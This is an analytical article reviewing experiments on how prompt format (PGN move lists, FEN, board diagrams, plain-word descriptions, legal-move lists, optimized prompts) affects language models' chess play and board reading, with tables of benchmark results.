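| Whole game in numbered SAN | large gain | large gain |
| Whole game in words, such as "knight to f3" | small gain | large gain |
| Only the last two moves in numbered SAN | much of the gain | little gain |
| A row of dots as long as the game | no gain | some gain |

The second and third rows are the most useful. The dots are a weaker test, because a model might need special training before it could use empty tokens. Giving a completion model the PGN record twice would also be a useful test. PGN is already familiar to that model, so a second copy should improve its play only if the extra computation helps.

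Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but several informal results suggest that models play better when the prompt is familiar text. In Acher's matches, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1750 Elo after reading the game record once and writing only its move. In Chapman's tests, the model played better with whole-game prompts than with move-by-move prompts, although it wrote only its move in both cases.

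Extra output didn't help by itself, either. ChatGPT-3.5 reportedly kept making legal moves for longer without explanations, even though explanations give a model many more tokens. In a discussion under *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the writer described a game in which GPT-3.5 had to keep a FEN of the position. It had trouble with the FEN from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7 and made many more from about move 13. GPT-3.5 had probably seen few FEN strings, and an incorrect FEN is worse than none, although a correct one should be more useful than a copied move list because it shows where every piece stands.

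The same discussion includes a rough test of whether repeating the game record helps. A reader asked whether ChatGPT broke down after 20 to 30 moves because the first prompt had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The writer replied that it also broke down in a new conversation with the special prompt and the full current record. By move 25, the old conversation contained 25 increasingly long records, while the new one contained only one. If rereading the game gave the model much useful extra computation, it should have played better in the old conversation.

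These results come from a few games with old models, and both causes could have contributed to them. Familiar text also can't fully explain the performance of models that reason at length, since their reasoning looks nothing like a PGN file.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published retest of move replay on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest result comes from *ChessArena*, where models read the move history but did not have to write it out again. Including the history in the prompt changed scores by only 1% to 5% in one mode of play, and *ChessArena* included it mainly so that models could avoid draws by fivefold repetition. PGN notation did improve performance when the prompt did not list the legal moves, which the paper attributes to PGN's similarity to the training text.

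*Game Arena* (2026), a platform for matches between language models, gives each model the position as a FEN and the move history, and asks it to reason step by step. Its designers wanted a neutral, minimal prompt and expected reasoning to improve the moves. They included the history partly because it might help a model adapt to its opponent. A reasoning model can replay the moves when useful, so an instruction to do so may add little.

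More recently, Lesort and colleagues let automatic optimisers choose worked examples for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small 2026 model. One of the resulting prompts contains four examples, each giving a FEN, the side to move, a list of legal moves and the answer in UCI. None of the examples includes a game record, so their effect can't confirm or refute Dynomight's result.

Player reports suggest that newer chat models need these tricks less. GPT-4 already played long legal games in ordinary conversation. One person told GPT-4.5, a chat model from 2025, to play as Magnus Carlsen, entered one move at a time and asked only for the next move. They judged its play to be roughly at the level of a good club player. ChatGPT-3.5 had failed by move 14 with the same layout. Without a match under both prompts, it is unclear how much stronger GPT-4.5 would have been if each prompt had included the full game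 record.

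## Board string, diagram or move list: ablations in full games and in training

By 2025, many experimenters had switched from giving models a game record to giving them the current position. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on full games to see how much the position's format matters.

In the standard set-up, every turn starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of earlier moves. The prompt tells the model to act as a professional chess player and offers three actions: get the current board, get the legal moves in UCI notation, or make a move. The board is a diagram of Unicode chess symbols. A model loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action, or if it uses ten exchanges without moving. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

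In the ablations, two reasoning models at low reasoning effort each played 30 games per setting against an opponent that played random moves. A model that draws every game scores 50%.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in the prompt, moving is the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
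| Letter diagram instead of Unicode | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| FEN instead of Unicode | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, no access to legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Earlier moves added, moving is the only action | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Model plays White instead of Black | 78.3% | 83.3% |

In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini scored 15 percentage points higher with a diagram made of ordinary letters than with the Unicode one, and another 6.7 points higher with FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored only 1.6 points higher with either format than with the Unicode diagram. These differences are in percentage points, although the paper describes them as percentages.

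Chance can strongly affect results over thirty games. In a longer run of the standard set-up, o4-mini's results work out to 32 wins, 41 draws and one loss. If losses were as rare in the other settings, the 95% margin for the difference between two settings would be roughly 9 to 12 points. FEN's lead over the Unicode diagram is well above that margin, but its lead over the letter diagram is not. Grok 3 Mini gained 16.6 points from playing White, more than from any change to its prompt, although moving first should hardly matter against a random opponent.

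The two diagrams contain the same information, and neither includes castling rights, so missing information can't explain o4-mini's 15-point gain. The symbols are a more likely cause, because a tokenizer may split a rare chess symbol into several tokens and the model has probably seen far fewer boards drawn that way. The test may understate the difference, since every illegal move triggers an error message that gives the position in FEN, whatever format is being tested.

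Grok 3 Mini may have had a different problem. It reached the 100-move limit in 33 of its 52 games with the standard set-up, which suggests that it had trouble forcing checkmate, and a clearer board would not help much with that.

Putting the same Unicode diagram and the legal moves in the prompt, so that o4-mini no longer had to request them through actions, raised its score by 23.4 points, about as much as switching to FEN did. The gain came from removing those requests, though a researcher comparing the two versions might attribute it to much better chess. The gains from FEN and from the simpler procedure may overlap, since either change brings the score close to 100%.

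### Adding the earlier moves

Adding the game record raised o4-mini's score by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance, but its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%, and its score rose by 13.3 points.

A large drop in blunders can leave the score nearly unchanged because o4-mini hardly ever lost to the random opponent. It gave up points through draws, mostly by reaching the move limit or by stalemate, where the opponent has no legal move but is not in check. The two blunder rates also come from different games, and so from different positions.

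These reasoning models blundered less often with the move history, even though half of the added moves were random and random moves had made Karvonen's small networks play much worse. In this test, any harm from imitating those moves was therefore smaller than the benefit of knowing the earlier moves. Kolasani and colleagues had left the history out partly because it made some models worse at following instructions in early trials.

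When moving was the only action, adding the record lowered both scores slightly. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

All of these tests gave the model the earlier moves in addition to a board. None replaced the board with a move list, so they can't show which is better.

### Training models on different formats

Training experiments do compare these formats. In the one by Hwang and colleagues, a FEN, a PGN move list and both together worked about equally well. They rewarded each answer according to a chess network's estimate of the winning chances after the move, so a decent second-best move still earned partial reward. They published the format comparison only as curves, without numbers for the small differences.

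The models could score similarly with both formats without reading them equally well. The list of legal moves in the prompt also reveals a lot about a position, so a model could choose a move from it while making little use of the board.

One of their transcripts shows how poorly a trained model could read a FEN. White had a king, a queen and three pawns, but the trained Qwen2.5-7B described two queens and a rook on the first rank. It then discussed the listed moves one by one and chose Qxd5, which loses the queen because a black pawn and a rook both defend the captured pawn. Another listed move, Qxd4, would have taken an undefended rook. The two captures look almost the same in SAN, so the model needed the board to tell them apart.

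Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, tested three board formats on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters before training it. An ordinary FEN, a FEN with spaces between its characters and a letter diagram with labelled ranks and files all gave similar results. But the results may have been similar because the untrained model was so bad at chess that it could hardly use any of the formats.

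They chose the diagram after reading the model's answers and examining how the tokenizer split each format:

- In an ordinary FEN, the tokenizer merges some neighbouring pieces, such as PPP or RK, into one token. Ranks with the same number of squares therefore take up different numbers of tokens.
- Spaces separate the pieces, but a space and a digit take two tokens, whereas a space and a letter take one.
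- The diagram gives every square its own character. However, an empty square at the end of a line merges with the line break, and a piece in the same place does not.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues noticed the last problem too late to fix it in their training. They recommend adding a space before each line break, which makes all the rows consistent.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* offers a theoretical reason to prefer FEN. A model that reads a move list has to learn two functions, one that turns the moves into a board and one that picks a move from the board:

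move = choose(board(earlier moves))

A model that reads a FEN needs only the second:

move = choose(board)

With equal capacity and training, the first model has more to learn. A FEN omits the earlier positions needed to detect draws by repetition, but this matters in few games.

The two FEN models found Stockfish's best move far more often than the move-list model did, which is consistent with the theory. But the FEN models also had an advantage in their training data, where each position came with Stockfish's best move as the answer, while the move-list model learned from whole games in which full-strength Stockfish played White and a weaker engine, rated between 1200 and 3100, played Black.

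The networks also differed. One FEN model could use the whole string at once, whereas the move-list model read from left to right. The other FEN model, a Llama, also read from left to right, but it had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with the move-list model's 50 million. Unlike the move-list model, it had already been trained on general text, and its prompt listed the legal moves. The results are compatible with a large advantage for FEN, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from the format.

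The same researchers tried more than a dozen prompts on Llama and a second model, Pythia, before training either model. The six best prompts all contained a FEN and a list of legal moves in SAN. One cast the model as a grandmaster, one named Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish as the players, and another placed the position in a FEN tag like those in a PGN header. They reported that the grandmaster role and an instruction to choose a move from the list worked best.

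The untrained Llama found Stockfish's best move in only about 0.6% of positions, while a random choice among thirty legal moves would find it about 3% of the time. At that accuracy, the prompt mainly affects whether the model writes a usable move, so the comparison is weak evidence of which prompt leads to good chess.

### SAN against UCI

Hwang's team attributed SAN's clear advantage over UCI to SAN being more common in pretraining data. Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew that SAN was probably more familiar to models but chose UCI because they expected SAN's complicated rules to cause errors.

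One of their side results supports the familiarity explanation. They instructed larger models to use UCI when writing explanations of chess moves as training material, but many of the explanations used SAN. The larger models evidently had a strong tendency to discuss chess in SAN.

The smaller model still learned to play in UCI, and its final version outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model, on several of the team's chess tests. The result probably differs from Hwang's because of the amount and type of training. Hwang's models went straight into reinforcement learning on a fairly small set of puzzle positions, whereas Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained their best model on about 120 million tokens, which included many positions paired with the best move or a line of good moves. After that much training, a model depends less on what it learned about notation in pretraining.

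Repeating Hwang's experiment without the check and checkmate signs would show how much of SAN's advantage came from those hints rather than from familiarity.

Experimenters can also combine the two notations or accept both. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes training text that writes a move as the piece, its starting square and its destination, plus any captured piece. This keeps SAN's piece name and UCI's starting square, so the reader doesn't need to know the rules for abbreviating moves or remember which piece stood on the starting square. The format is new to the model, though, and needs a lot of training data. In *ChessArena*, the harness looks for a UCI move first and accepts SAN if it finds none, so a model that reverts to SAN, its usual notation, doesn't lose a turn.

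### Why move lists worked in 2023 and boards work now

A move list brought out surprisingly strong chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, while later reasoning models do well from a FEN. At least five differences could explain the change:

- Completion models had seen many PGN games and few FEN strings followed by a good move.
- Reasoning models can work through a board before answering.
- Later prompts often list the legal moves, which makes up for errors in reading the board.
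- Chat prompts often split the game into messages, so the move list no longer looks like PGN.
- Newer models may have trained on more chess problems in FEN.

*ChessArena* provides the most useful data on this question. Its researchers tested models on the same 1,000 positions in several formats, with and without a list of legal moves. One format gave the FEN. Another gave the game as a conversation, with one move per message and 47 turns on average, and told the model to reconstruct the board. In both, the model could write an analysis before its move. These are the results without a list of legal moves:

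| Model | Legal, FEN | Legal, conversation | Top three, FEN | Top three, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
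| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |

"Top three" is the share of all replies that matched one of Stockfish's three best moves. The first four models are chat models and the last four are reasoning models.

The chat models made legal moves at least as often from the conversation as from the FEN. Claude's 9-point gain and Qwen's 11-point gain are too large to be chance, but the differences for the other two chat models could be. All four reasoning models did much worse with the conversation, and Doubao's rate of legal moves fell by more than half. So whether a move list or a FEN works better depends heavily on the type of model.

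*ChessArena* examined the replies to find out why. The reasoning models tried to rebuild the board from the moves, which became difficult in long games. Their legal replies came from clearly shorter conversations than their illegal ones. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, and game length had little effect on whether chat models replied legally. The paper calls continuing from the last move lazy, but it resembles how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played so well from a PGN file.

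The list of legal moves cannot be the whole explanation, because the reasoning models did better from a FEN even without the list. The results fit the idea that reasoning training makes a FEN more useful because the model can then turn a compact string into facts that it uses in later steps. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) includes an example in which the model reads a FEN rank by rank, lists every white piece with its square, follows a bishop's diagonals until they are blocked, and then chooses a move.

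This benefit seems to depend on training in how to reason, since letting chat models write an analysis first did little for most of them. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 made legal moves 74.0% of the time when it had to answer from the FEN immediately and 71.6% when it could write first. Claude's rate fell from 75.2% to 68.4% with writing. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 clearly benefited, rising from 56.3% to 63.7%.

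The data can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of layout. The conversation put every move in its own message, a layout Chapman had found to work poorly, and the prompts asked for moves in UCI. None of the models in the table received a single, ordinary numbered SAN list. Their results could therefore understate how well a chat model, and perhaps a reasoning model, can play from a good move list.

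GPT-4o's results suggest that a chat model can play much better with a list of the game's moves. Dynomight got it to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it three examples and having it repeat the whole game before each move. In the standard set-up of *LLM CHESS*, which has no game record, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o won one of 30 games against the random opponent, drew 27 and lost two. The set-ups also differed in their examples, actions and board symbols, so the missing record may not be the only cause. Still, a board and access to the legal moves were not enough for GPT-4o to play as well as it could with a game record.

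The theory from *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* doesn't contradict this, because it concerns which format is easier to learn from when a model has plenty of training in both. A completion model from 2023 had probably been trained on far more move lists than positions in the other format, so it had already learned the format that is harder in theory.

None of these studies tests whether newer training data contains more chess problems written in FEN, and developers rarely publish enough detail to check. The reasoning models in the table are also newer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and more capable in other ways.

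A better comparison would use one set of positions and no list of legal moves. Each model would see every position in four formats: a numbered SAN list in one message, the same moves split across messages, a FEN, and a FEN inside a PGN header followed by a move number. The last format looks like a game file but has no move history. If a completion model played well from it, that would suggest the layout matters more than the move history. Running the same reasoning model at several levels of effort would show whether FEN's advantage grows with the amount of reasoning.

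### Does a list of legal moves help?

Researchers disagree about lists of legal moves more than about any other part of the prompt. Dynomight found that the lists made play worse, but Hwang's team found that their models learned nothing useful without them. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model to choose moves without a list, and it learned well.

The two training results are compatible. Hwang's models had so little chess knowledge that without a move list they probably produced few good moves for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Dionisopoulos and colleagues had already trained their model on many good moves, so reinforcement learning could build on those.

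In *LLM CHESS*, removing access to the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 26.6 points and o4-mini's by 8.3, though o4-mini's drop is small enough to be chance. The main text reports a gain for o4-mini because it compares a FEN version without legal moves to the standard Unicode version. The appendix makes the right comparison, with FEN in both versions. Removing the list also gave the models one fewer action to manage, and simpler procedures raised scores elsewhere in the study, so the benefit of the list itself may be larger than these drops.

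Adding a list of legal moves to the prompt can help a model play legal moves without helping it play good ones. In *ChessArena*'s tests on fixed positions given as FEN, the list raised GPT-4.1's rate of legal moves from 71.6% to 97.5%, but the share of its replies among Stockfish's top three moves fell from 29.3% to 25.9%. That share also fell from 40.5% to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62.0% to 58.7% for o3. Each drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that a list can distract a model that already finds good moves.

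Weaker models benefited more. The top-three share rose by 8 to 10 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. These models had often replied with illegal moves, and the move list gave them another chance to choose a reasonable one.

This may also explain Dynomight's result. If the later prompts kept the first experiment's retries and grammar, the harness already prevented most of the harm from illegal moves, so a list of legal moves could do little except distract the model. If a harness instead forfeits the game after a few illegal replies, the same list could prevent many forfeits, even if it made the average legal move slightly worse.

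## Reading a position from FEN, a move list or plain words

A model can choose a bad move because it has lost track of the pieces or because it misjudges a position it has tracked correctly. Games and move tests don't separate these two failures. *Can Language Models Reason Through Chess?*, a student report by Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and colleagues, describes a game between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and a weakened Stockfish. o1 received the whole board in words and moved a bishop to c5, where a white pawn on d4 could take it. The report prints o1's reasoning for the move, which included the pressure it would put on d4. The model had apparently identified the right square but failed to account for the pawn's ability to capture the bishop.

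Questions about the position, rather than the best move, can separate a model's ability to read the board from its ability to judge the position. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues tests both. According to a Lichess blog post, *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on scored 97% on questions about rules and board states, such as spotting a check or giving the position after a series of moves, and 77% on short tactics. When it had to pick the engine's evaluation from five options 200 centipawns apart, it was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 97% is an average over several tasks, some of them easy, but a model that scores so high on them is unlikely to be failing the evaluations mainly because it can't read the board.

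### The same position in FEN and in words

Hu and colleagues took 500 positions from rated Lichess games, each 8 to 20 half-moves into the game, and asked six models to evaluate every position twice, once from the FEN and once from a description in words. The models gave their evaluations in centipawns from White's point of view and did not suggest moves.

The template for the descriptions gives the side to move, each player's pieces grouped by type ("White pieces: King g1; Rook f1, a1; Bishop g5, b5" and so on), any castling rights and the two counters. That example comes from this position:

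```
r3kbnr/pppb1ppp/2n5/1B2p1B1/4P3/2P2N2/PP3PPP/RN1q1RK1 w kq - 0 9
```

Black's queen is on d1 and White has no queen, but it is White's turn, and the rook on f1 can take the queen and make the material level. A model that only counts pieces will evaluate the position as lost for White. Neither form includes the capture. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* describes the texts as covering king safety, material balance and threats, which would have given the model part of the analysis, but the published example only restates the FEN.

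The table sorts the 500 pairs of answers by outcome. A "mate score" is one above 10,000 centipawns, a range the prompt reserved for forced checkmates. The mean gap covers only pairs of ordinary scores.

| Model | Mean gap (centipawns) | Within 300 | Over 300 apart | Mate score | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 36 | 441 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 487 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 472 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
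| DeepSeek Chat | 121 | 465 | 31 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 299 | 115 | 9 | 77 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 476 | 271 | 124 | 0 | 105 |

For four of the models, the format hardly mattered. GPT-5.1's evaluations from FEN differed from Stockfish's by 112 centipawns on average, and switching to words changed them by less than half that much. Gemini's evaluations differed more between FEN and words (261 centipawns) than they did from Stockfish's (200). Grok's differed from Stockfish's by 533 centipawns, and by nearly as much between the two formats.

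These gaps probably overstate the effect of format, because each model received each input only once. Even at temperature 0, a hosted model can give different answers to the same request, and Gemini's answers could vary more because it was the only one of the six that reasoned before answering. Sending the same FEN twice would have helped show how much answers vary when the format stays the same. The instructions also differed slightly. The FEN prompt told the model to validate the string and warned that the board might be rotated or mirrored, while the other prompt told it to reconstruct the board mentally.

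A small gap is also weak evidence of chess skill. A model that answered +30 to everything would have a gap of zero, and would often be roughly right so early in a game. Hu and colleagues compared only the FEN answers with Stockfish's evaluations, so their results show how closely the two forms agree, but not which one leads to better evaluations.

### Grid, words and FEN in a small model

The student report by Dionisopoulos and colleagues does compare the forms by the moves they produce, though with a very weak player. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters saw about 100 positions in each format, always with a list of the legal moves:

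| Format | Legal move | Illegal move | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEN | 36 | 29 | 33 |
| Words | 32 | 55 | 11 |
| Grid | 22 | 63 | 14 |

FEN's lead over words is only four replies, which is well within chance. The lead is much larger if only replies that contained a move are counted (55% legal against 37%), but this leaves out a third of the FEN replies, and those may have been for the hardest positions. The grid did worst, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. But the model could have copied a legal move from the list without looking at the board, so the table is weak evidence of how well it read any of the formats.

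The students did not trust the FEN result. They found that the model's reasoning about the board was more sensible when the prompt described the position in words. Given a FEN, the model explained the move g3g2 as a pawn going from g4 to g3 and then capturing a rook on e6 or d5. It correctly named squares that a bishop on e7 could reach when given the description. The students acknowledged that these were single examples, but they used the description in most of their later experiments.

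Listing the pieces and their squares didn't help much. Only 17% of the same model's answers were legal when it was asked for the legal moves of one randomly chosen piece. Two larger models reached 38% and 54%, but those figures are doubtful because the legal and illegal shares reported for them don't add up to 100%. With a list, the model doesn't have to count squares, but it still has to apply the rules for how a bishop moves and account for what is in the way.

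Studies that use plain words also differ in what they test. The students' template gives the side to move and the pieces, one type per line, but omits the counters that Hu's template includes. Chapman put the moves, rather than the board, into words.

### Mirrored, colour-swapped and rotated boards

Ordinary opening positions are where a FEN should be easiest to read, since the training data must contain many similar strings. Hu and colleagues also changed the board in ways that leave the chess the same:

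- A mirror image exchanges the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file and so on. The evaluation should stay the same.
- A colour swap turns the board upside down and makes every white piece black and every black piece white. An evaluation of +300 should become −300.
- A half-turn rotates the board by 180 degrees and leaves the colours alone. Pawns can only move forward, so this preserves the evaluation only if the position has none.

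These positions came from random legal moves, with the pawns removed for the half-turn. Each percentage below is the share of 500 pairs in which both scores were ordinary and were consistent to within 300 centipawns, with the mean gap in brackets.

| Model | Mirror | Colour swap | Half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.0% (235) | 77.4% (254) | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.2% (181) | 71.0% (217) | 2.8% |
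| Kimi K2 Turbo | 71.0% (95) | 50.0% (368) | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% (196) | 75.4% (199) | 3.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.8% (517) | 34.0% (786) | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2% (747) | 32.2% (777) | 3.6% |

In one colour-swapped pair, Stockfish gave −447 for the original board and +425 for the swapped one. Claude answered −450 both times, so its first evaluation nearly matched Stockfish's, but its second had the wrong player winning. DeepSeek gave −150 and +150, which is consistent but understates the advantage.

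Every model failed on positions rotated by a half-turn, apparently because it misread the FEN string. The prompt told models to give no score if a position was illegal. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions got no score, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those answers, the model said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The white king stood on the seventh or eighth rank in 444 of the 500 rotated positions. A FEN normally lists Black's pieces there, so a model that relies on the usual arrangement could easily assign the king to the wrong side or count a second one.

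The positions also had no pawns, which is unusual, and in 223 pairs the original had castling rights that the rotated version lacked. But the unrotated boards had equally unusual sets of pieces, and the models refused far fewer of them.

The half-turn column omits mean gaps because they are misleading. The paper's original abstract reported a "catastrophic degradation" of more than 2,500 centipawns for GPT-5.1 under rotation and called Claude and Kimi robust. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* repeats the point about GPT-5.1. The revised text withdraws the comparison. GPT-5.1's average came from 366 pairs, most of them failures, while Claude's came from the 48 pairs to which it had given two ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude did equally badly when measured by the share of consistent pairs.

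A model can refuse to score a position without having read it correctly. On 500 illegal positions, for example with a white pawn on the first rank, Gemini declined to give a score 96.0% of the time, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude 79.2%, Kimi 74.0%, Grok 55.6% and DeepSeek 44.2%. Grok scored nearly half of these illegal boards, but it also refused at least one of the two legal boards in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs.

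Work by Pleiss and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, suggests the same. Without reasoning, GPT models gave a legal move only about a quarter of the time when the pieces were scattered at random. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's moves were nearly always legal, but each still worsened its position by about three pawns on average. Reasoning seems to improve how well the models read an unfamiliar board much more than how well they judge it, though random boards are also hard to judge.

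### Turning a move list into a position

A model given a PGN prompt has to work out the position from the moves, and an ordinary test of move quality doesn't show how much went wrong at that step. Aidan Cooper's benchmark PGN2FEN (2025) tests this step separately by giving the model a list of moves and asking for the FEN of the final position.

Take a common opening, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6, which leads to this position:

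```
r1bqkbnr/1ppp1ppp/p1n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 4
```

White now takes the knight, Black takes back with a pawn, and White castles:

| Move | Change to the FEN | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Bxc6 | 1B2p3 becomes 4p3, and p1n5 becomes p1B5 | Leaving the bishop on b5 as well |
| 4... dxc6 | 1ppp1ppp becomes 1pp2ppp, and p1B5 becomes p1p5 | Writing 1pp1ppp, which has only seven squares |
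| 5. O-O | RNBQK2R becomes RNBQ1RK1, KQkq becomes kq, and the first counter goes from 0 to 1 | Moving the king without the rook, or deleting only the K |

The correct result is:

```
r1bqkbnr/1pp2ppp/p1p5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 5
```

A capture changes two ranks of the FEN, but the move notation names only the square where the piece lands. When the bishop leaves b5, "1B2" becomes "4", so the model has to add up the empty squares as well as delete the bishop. Castling removes both of a player's castling rights. Moving or capturing a rook can also remove one, and the move list doesn't mark the loss.

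Some of these mistakes, such as a wrong counter, would almost never affect the next move. But if the model mistakenly leaves a bishop on b5, it may try to capture it with 5... axb5, which is illegal because a pawn can't move diagonally to an empty square. A harness would record an illegal move, but not that the move was sensible in the slightly different position the model had reconstructed.

Errors should accumulate as a game gets longer. If a model updates the board correctly after 99% of half-moves and the errors are independent, it has the right position after 20 half-moves in 82% of games and after 80 half-moves in 45%. Some errors disappear, for instance when a misplaced piece is captured. In *ChessArena*, the reasoning models' illegal replies came from longer games, which is consistent with errors accumulating.

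Scores also depend on how the answer is marked. If the whole FEN string has to match, a wrong move counter is penalized as much as a missing queen. A correct answer can also fail to match, because after 1. e4 the PGN standard puts e3 in the en passant field, while many programs write a hyphen unless an enemy pawn could capture. Scoring the 64 squares separately avoids both problems but is lenient, since most squares stay the same for long stretches of a game.

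Writing a FEN is also a separate skill. GPT-3.5 could play long legal games from a move list but still fail to keep a FEN up to date, so a poor conversion score doesn't prove that a model can't track the board. *ChessGPT* trained models to convert move lists to FEN, among other tasks, and they did so with high accuracy.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* avoids the problem for models trained on UCI moves. The prompt gives the game so far, followed by only the start square of the next move. For example, if the prompt is e2e4 e7e5 followed by f1, the model should answer e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, because the piece on f1 is a bishop and its diagonal is open. If the model answers g3, it has probably mistaken the piece for a knight or lost track of it. This method tests one square at a time and requires no FEN, but a chat model that works in SAN would first have to be adapted to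 UCI notation.

### The argument against FEN

Some practitioners advise against FEN altogether. Antonov's reasons, in the Wolfram forum discussion *Don’t use Forsyth-Edwards notation (FEN) to play chess with LLMs*, include that FEN omits the earlier moves and that PGN databases are abundant. Antonov adds that a game written as FENs would repeat nearly the whole board at every move, whereas PGN records each move as one small step, which is easier to predict.

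Antonov lists these points without test results, and most of them concern training. They are good reasons to expect a completion model to do better with PGN, but they don't show which prompt suits an existing model. In *ChessArena*, only the reasoning models made legal moves clearly more often when given a FEN. *ChessArena* also tested board reading directly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking matched most of the pieces correctly from a FEN, but all three played much worse than that result would suggest.

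The rotated boards are better evidence for Antonov's side than anything in the forum post, since they show that models can misread a FEN badly when it doesn't look like a normal game. Few real games have a white king on the eighth rank, so this probably has little effect in most matches. Endgames are the most likely exception, because most of the pawns are gone and the kings move up the board. Asking models the same questions about which piece stands where in such endgames, in FEN and in words, would show whether the FEN string itself causes the errors.

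## Automatic search for better chess prompts

People wrote nearly all the prompts in the experiments so far by hand, so a poor result might only mean that nobody had found the right wording. Prompt optimizers automate the search. The target model stays fixed while a program changes its instruction, its worked examples or both. Most optimizers follow roughly the same loop:

1. The target model tries a batch of training puzzles, and the optimizer scores its replies.
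2. The optimizer proposes a change. To get a new instruction, it asks a second language model, the meta-model, to write one. To get examples, it copies puzzles that the target model solved, with their answers, into the prompt.
3. It scores the new prompt, keeps the best ones found so far and repeats the process.
4. The experimenter tests the final prompt on puzzles that the optimizer has not used.

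### An early trial with move lists

DSPy, a programming framework for language models, includes several optimizers that search for better prompts. An experiment on the site raw.sh applied DSPy to Lichess puzzles, and 吴建明利驰软件 (2024) reposted the work in Chinese in August 2024 as *基于DSPy和微调,提升Chat模型解决国际象棋难题的能力*. The prompt gave each game as a PGN move list, and GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini wrote out their reasoning before giving a move in SAN. DSPy's MIPROv2 optimizer searched for a better instruction and a set of solved puzzles to include with it.

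Both models solved clearly more puzzles with the optimized prompt than without examples. They improved again when the harness flagged illegal replies and let them retry.

The optimized prompt contained five solved puzzles, two of them with written reasoning. The reasoning for one began with a copy of the whole move list, apparently by mistake, but performance dropped when the experimenter removed it. The optimizer may have found move replay by accident some months before Dynomight described it, although the repost doesn't show whether the models copied the game in their own replies.

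### Six optimizers on eight models

The largest such study on chess is by Lesort and colleagues. They split 1,118 Lichess puzzles, rated from 400 to 2800, evenly into training and test sets. Puzzles rated below 2000 required one or two moves from the solver, and harder ones required three to five. Each request gave the position as a FEN with a list of legal moves in UCI, and every search began from the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

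They ran six optimizers three times each on eight target models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the meta-model:

- BootstrapFewShot adds examples that the target model solved and leaves the instruction alone.
- BootstrapRandomSearch builds many such sets of examples and keeps the one with the best score.
- COPRO has the meta-model write several instructions, then refines the best ones. It adds no examples.
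- MIPROv2 searches combinations of instructions and examples, using earlier scores to decide what to try next.
- SIMBA compares successful and failed replies, then adds either a rule or a solved example.
- GEPA has the meta-model read feedback on errors and rewrite the prompt. It keeps any prompt that is best on some of the puzzles, even if its average is lower.

GEPA and SIMBA received different feedback for unreadable replies, illegal moves, and legal but wrong moves. The feedback for a legal but wrong move included advice for the model to "reassess forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies".

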